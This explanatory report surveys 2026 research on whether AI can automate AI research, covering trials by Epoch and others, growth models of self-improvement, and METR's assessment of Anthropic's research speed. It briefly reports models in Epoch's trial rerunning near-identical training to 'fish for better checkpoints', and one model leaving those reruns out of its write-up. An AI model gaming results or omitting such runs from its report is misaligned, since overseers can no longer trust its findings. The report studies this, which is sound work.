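*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial of whether AI models could invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI, and no internet access, to develop a new method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting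 for that. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the data given to a model differ from its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

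The third test isolated the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight new AI research problems, each with a score to improve. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat that standard, and its efficiency was equivalent, on average, to having 2.3 times as much computing time. The plausible range, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because there were only eight problems.

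The engineering results support Patel's view most. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU servers, and they needed human help with only one software fault. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But Owen and Bye found that two newer models still couldn't match the SDPO paper, even though both had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt only part of the method, and Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

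Opus 4.8 chose experiments much better when it had a score to guide it. In TasteVal, it did almost as well as the best human experts, with a multiplier of 0.84. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open question, it chose badly. One of the two agents planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, and when they failed, it concluded that none could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion a huge leap. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

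Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score directly by hiding it on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't. Still, both falls are in the direction we would expect if Wu's objection is correct.

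Perhaps AI reviewers could supply the missing measure. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It noticed many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer, if reliable, could help to train better researchers. They couldn't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

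Models are also poor at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human experts in TasteVal first measured how much a score varies when nothing important changes, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. In Epoch's trial, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training and kept the best outcomes. Fable 5 described some of these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Yet when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with Sol, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. A fully automated loop would require using such a system's findings in the next model without checking them, and a company could not do that safely.

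None of the tests found a clear case of invention by AI. In TasteVal, a model sorted 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, some changed a part substantially, and none contained a new part. None of the human experts' solutions did either. Eight small problems with a 40-hour limit may not require invention, so this result doesn't show that AI lacks an ability to invent that people have.

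Epoch's trial is better evidence of a gap, since people did invent SDPO. But the comparison is harsh, because SDPO is a published success and researchers seldom publish ideas that failed. An ordinary researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it. Fable 5's failure is particularly hard to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

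Each team also chose conditions that favoured one answer. Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems that are quick to score. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, their graders knew that AI had written the work, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose all of this and concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on answering open questions and how much on raising well-defined scores.

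These results are a poor guide to 2027 because models are improving so quickly. In TasteVal, the efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results faster.

Patel could accept nearly all of this evidence. If the next important method is a new combination of known parts, and a computer can calculate a score that reveals its value, then systems like Opus 5.5 already have much of what they need to find it. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues recorded are much more serious if finding the method requires recognizing that the usual question is the wrong one. Douglas describes the transformer as the first kind of discovery, but one example can't show that the next discovery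 will be the same kind.

Even then, somebody would have to check that the new method improved more than the score. A company could let AI researchers improve a training recipe using only automatic measures, then train two otherwise identical models, one with the old recipe and one with the new. Outside experts could give both models jobs that nobody had used as a test, such as running an office for a month. None of the three groups tried this. If the new model did the jobs much better, that would be direct evidence that narrow skill at AI research can produce broad ability. Reed predicts that only the automatic measures would improve.

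## Calculating whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away

Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress speeds up if they get better at research faster than good ideas run out, and slows down otherwise. Economists had equations for this balance long before anyone applied them to AI, and you need little more than school algebra to follow them.

### One equation with three outcomes

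Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. The simplest model of a feedback loop makes that speed depend on the level A has already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the doubling times if the first one takes a year.

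| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the last row, the doubling times of 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never total more than 24 months, so A passes every finite level before the end of the second year. When r is 1.5, this takes about 41 months. The equation may still describe a long stretch of real growth before it fails.

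### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology, and most recent work on self-improving AI starts from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time repeat one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, and progress slows.

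AI changes where the labour comes from. If AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the computing power, C, multiplied by A, because a company can run twice as many copies of a system that is twice as efficient. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. With the chips fixed, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

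Suppose λ is 0.6. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which by itself multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 (2^0.6). If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.76. Together, the two effects raise the growth rate by 15 per cent, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.8, the greater difficulty outweighs the larger workforce, and each doubling takes 15 per cent more time than the last.

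In this derivation, better AI just means more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and thinks it is something of a lower bound, since the systems could work on becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run.

### The return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's notation, this is the ratio λ ÷ β. The ratio passes 1 at the same point as the exponent, but their values generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. It is clearer to call the ratio the return to research and keep r for the exponent.

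Eth and Davidson explain the ratio with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two systems. In one version, the next doubling needs 6 papers, which two systems write in three months, and the one after that needs 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer, so progress is dying away. In the other version, the second doubling needs 3 papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes about 1.1 months. If the pattern continues, efficiency reaches infinity eight months after the start.

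A sceptic has to show that each doubling of efficiency needs more than twice as much work as the last. Pointing out that AI research has diminishing returns is not enough, because ideas get harder to find in both versions.

Even then, progress might not be slow. Suppose full automation cuts the doubling time to one month and the return to research is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Self-improvement is dying away throughout, yet software still becomes about 30 times as good in the first year. With a return of 3, the doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

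### Forethought's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at an AI company. Each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company gets no more chips and that nobody pauses to check for safety or legal problems. They also assume that progress depends equally on thinking and on the computing power available for experiments, which stays fixed.

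Four further assumptions are uncertain, so the simulation draws them at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the AI workforce (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

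Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p × (1/return − 1)) times as long as the last. With the middle values, this factor is 0.97, so each doubling is only about 3 per cent shorter than the last. The simulation also lowers the return after every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve on those chips.

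In 57 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years did. For progress within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 per cent. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from more computing and better software combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to each, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains.

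The immediate speed-up explains more of these results than the feedback does. If progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 per cent chance under the assumed range. Fitting in ten years would require a speed-up of 20, which has a 17 per cent chance. Both figures are almost the same as the simulation's. In some runs the feedback adds to the initial jump, while in others progress fades or reaches the limit, and over a year these effects nearly cancel out. Feedback matters much more over four months. Without it, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21 per cent instead of 41, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

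The speed-up is therefore the best place to start in disputing the 57 per cent. Its range is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses of how much overall progress would speed up ranged from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave higher figures, and Davidson and Houlden chose a range they considered cautious.

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of the return to research, 1.2, through a series of judgements. They start with 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition. They double this because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find easy new gains. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because people and earlier AI systems will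 already have used the easy ideas. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

The results hardly changed when Davidson and Houlden required training runs to get shorter as progress sped up. When they let AI's contribution build up over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 18 to 32 per cent, probably because that version assumed a higher return and more room for improvement. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously.

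### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The equation dA/dt = k × A^r assumes that every improvement helps immediately. In practice, somebody has to test an idea, train a model with it and put the model to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose each round takes a year and raises A by A². Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date. If A instead grows continuously, following dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after exactly one year. The only difference is the wait before each improvement takes effect.

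Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite total, A stays finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and their combined gains raise A above every level.

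Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows slowly but without limit, so A never reaches infinity, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and A reaches infinity even if the rounds add just 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to it.

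Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. If each round has a minimum length, a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. In models without rounds, such growth looks like a special case. The equation dA/dt = A × log A produces it, but a growth rate proportional to A^r leads to infinity for any r above 1.

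*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improvement research, also points out that larger gains do not automatically bring shorter rounds. But developers can choose to shorten them. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could use to cut training time to a third and still give the next model ten times as much effective computing. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum.

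The theorem also implies that faster-than-exponential growth in the data is not enough to show that a measure will become infinite by some future date. A measure of AI that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next, 30 the next and so on would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would still be finite on every future date.

### The same doublings with and without a floor

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop based on faster chips. Chip speeds were doubling every two years or so. If AI systems did the research behind this, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and

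2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

so chip speed would reach infinity at the end of year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 3 years and 9 months, as before. After that, there are four doublings a year. The table also shows the results for a minimum of six months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no floor | Three-month floor | Six-month floor |
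|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 256 |

Growth ends up exponential with either floor, but with a three-month floor, speed rises 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold when people did the research. If some step in AI research takes a minimum amount of time, that is enough to rule out infinite speed, but it rules out an explosion in the milder sense only if that minimum is long enough. Doubling the floor from three months to six leaves the system 32 times slower at the end of year 6.

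Ord expects real progress to go through roughly three stages, with growth first speeding up as machines replace people in the improvement process, then continuing at a steady, much higher rate, and finally leveling off near some limit. The minimum time an improvement takes varies greatly by kind. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, better initial training takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds. But the quickest improvements probably run out soon unless the underlying model also improves.

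Progress can also be dangerously fast without any acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed the same, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Testing the loop at its present strength

Forethought's simulation begins after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when people still do much of the work, and calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. It is if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

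return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

One estimate of the return to research is about 1. The return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and so have the main inputs, staff and chips, so the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 3.

To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computation gives a response of about 6.5, which means that multiplying the computation by 2.72 (the number e) adds about 6.5 points to the index. Doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in computation.

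They can't directly measure how much research speeds up as capability rises, so they work out how large the effect would have to be to keep the pace of progress steady. With a return to research of 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 index points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15 per cent more productive.

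To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain. The two models are 16 points apart, so the average gain per point is

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.386 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

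The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| AI made staff 12 times as productive | 1.01 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Research inputs grow tenfold a year instead of threefold | 0.27 |
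| The response of capability is 10 instead of 6.5 | 0.87 |
| The response of capability is 12 | 1.04 |

Epoch AI published the estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency in 2026, and using it alone reverses the conclusion. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would weaken the self-improvement loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

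The productivity figure is uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure also comes from the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not match the 16-point gap exactly. It measures how much faster staff work, and research as a whole usually speeds up by less.

However, 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each recent point would have added about 17 per cent (ln 2 ÷ 4), which is above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is a good reason to doubt that the loop had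 passed the threshold by mid-2026, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in 2027.

### When more copies are not enough

Jones's equation and Forethought's simulation treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

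Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With half of the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour for them, research capacity rises at most about sixfold under the model's main settings. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

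Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both the return for capability and the return for efficiency to be above 1. From past data, Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When a simulation drew the uncertain inputs at random, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases.

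That 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, because published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments or training could stop the loop even if both returns were above 1.

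### What the equations leave out

All these models reduce AI ability to one or two numbers, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both scales are valid, so whether AI progress is accelerating may depend on the measure.

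Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A model that never failed at the kinds of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, even though its accuracy would only have risen from nearly 100 per cent to 100 per cent.

The equations also assume that past relationships continue, or change smoothly in a way the modeller has chosen. They can't predict a new method that makes old limits irrelevant, or a dead end that no amount of research labour can overcome. Davidson and Houlden say their model therefore underestimates the chance of both extremes. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether growth will reach infinity, because slow growth in one period can give way to much faster growth later. A measured return above 1 is evidence that an explosion is coming, and a return below 1 is evidence against it, but near the threshold a small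 measurement error can reverse the prediction.

Most of the models describe a single developer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds several developers whose advances spread to one another, and the delay between making a discovery and using it. The industry's combined self-improvement loop might sustain itself even if one company's loop could not.

People's reactions are harder still to put into an equation, and none of the calculations above includes a board or a government that decides to switch the loop off. Forethought suggests that the public might demand restrictions whenever AI progress became frightening and relax them whenever it slowed, as governments did with rules during the Covid pandemic. Growth could then stay close to exponential, which would otherwise require the return to research to be almost exactly 1.

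## Checking the calculation against measurements and limits

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 the self-improvement loop had a little over half the strength needed to sustain acceleration, and they thought it was getting stronger. Their least certain input was how much AI speeds up research, which they took from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. On 5 November 2026, METR published a much more detailed examination of Anthropic.

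### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A few METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with combined hours equal to those of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

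The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty within one method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. The news agency AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

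The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the explanation that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did raise the possibility that Mythos Preview was an unusually large model whose lead over the trend would be temporary.

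Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

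Anthropic also had a motive to make AI's effect on its research speed look large. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Yet its public risk report in August had erred toward understating the effect, saying that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

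### How much faster the researchers would have to be

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through more training computation and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If each used to supply one unit of growth, the total has to rise from two units to four, and computation still supplies only one. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

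Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and the supply of computing power doesn't speed up. The pace of progress on algorithms then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that sustaining triple the pace for several months takes about ten times as much labour.

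Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for such claims. A company with a fourfold gain should be equally happy to keep its AI or trade it for staff who do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold gain. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

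Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but Cotra calls that figure very uncertain, and there are good reasons not to rely on the staff's figure either.

### Why code volume and staff surveys are weak measures

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Writing code is also only part of research, so a whole project speeds up by much less than the coding does.

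Surveys have different faults. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but nothing suggests that people have become better at estimating their own speed.

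Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI itself. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision. This share is a better measure than lines of code, though it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It still doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share can also rise because Claude takes on work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

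An experiment avoids most of these problems. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The full gain over working without AI could be much larger, since this comparison was with an older AI. But the result comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind of work on which AI helps most.

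METR's capability update of 20 November is consistent with the November assessment. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first study, and reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. This shows that models are improving faster, but not why, because more chips, more staff and better AI assistance would all shorten the doubling time.

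### Whether experiments hold everything back

An AI company could run a million automated researchers but have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Whether that limit would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

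Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they used total research computing. The estimate fell to about zero when they allowed for the growing size of the best models, which makes each full-size experiment more expensive.

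The table gives the speed-up in software progress if research labour rises and computing power stays fixed, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same dataset therefore supports both an explosion and no speed-up at all, depending on whether research needs full-size experiments. The usual reply is that much of it doesn't, because researchers test most ideas on small models first. Better algorithms also mean that every experiment needs less compute. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, and models are getting better at choosing which ones to run. A sceptic can answer that some ideas work very well in a small model but fail in a large one.

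METR's assessment would be strong evidence against an elasticity of zero if Anthropic's computing power for research had grown at its usual rate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this computing power probably grew faster. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting the extra chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

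This doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training computation, because Tadepalli is talking about computing power for research, much of which goes to experiments that never become a product. But the argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the figures that would show what it did are not public.

The correction greatly changes the estimate of AI's contribution. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone requires 5.3 times as much labour. If computing power for research grows in step with labour, each has to grow only 2.5-fold.

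### Gains that depend on scale

Another objection is that better algorithms may need bigger computers to be worth much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the period's important inventions from small models one at a time. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers judged from other work that the rest added less than another tenfold.

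Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it is modest in a small model and huge in a large one. Allowing for this brings the gain that can be explained to a factor of 6,930.

Suppose a new design halves the cost of training a small model, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. After five such increases, it cuts the cost 64-fold. A company with a fixed supply of chips would never get most of that saving. Estimates of algorithmic progress from a period when computing power was growing quickly may therefore be too high for models of a software explosion, which assume that it isn't.

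Anthropic's chief science officer has since given evidence on the other side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the best in the world at release, and outsiders' estimates of the computation have usually been too high. If so, recent gains did not depend on ever larger training runs, though they may still have depended on reaching the present scale, which is enormous by the standards of 2012.

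Kaplan's account makes the doubling that METR found easier to achieve. If algorithms already supplied 90 per cent of the growth, they have to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the total, and by Cotra's method that takes about 4.5 times as much labour rather than nine. Kaplan's account also suggests that the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used by Cunningham and colleagues may be too low. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the strength of the loop rises from 0.56 to 0.92.

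But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips can still matter when algorithms supply most of the progress, because researchers may use ever more chips to find those algorithms.

### Data, harder ideas and the length of training runs

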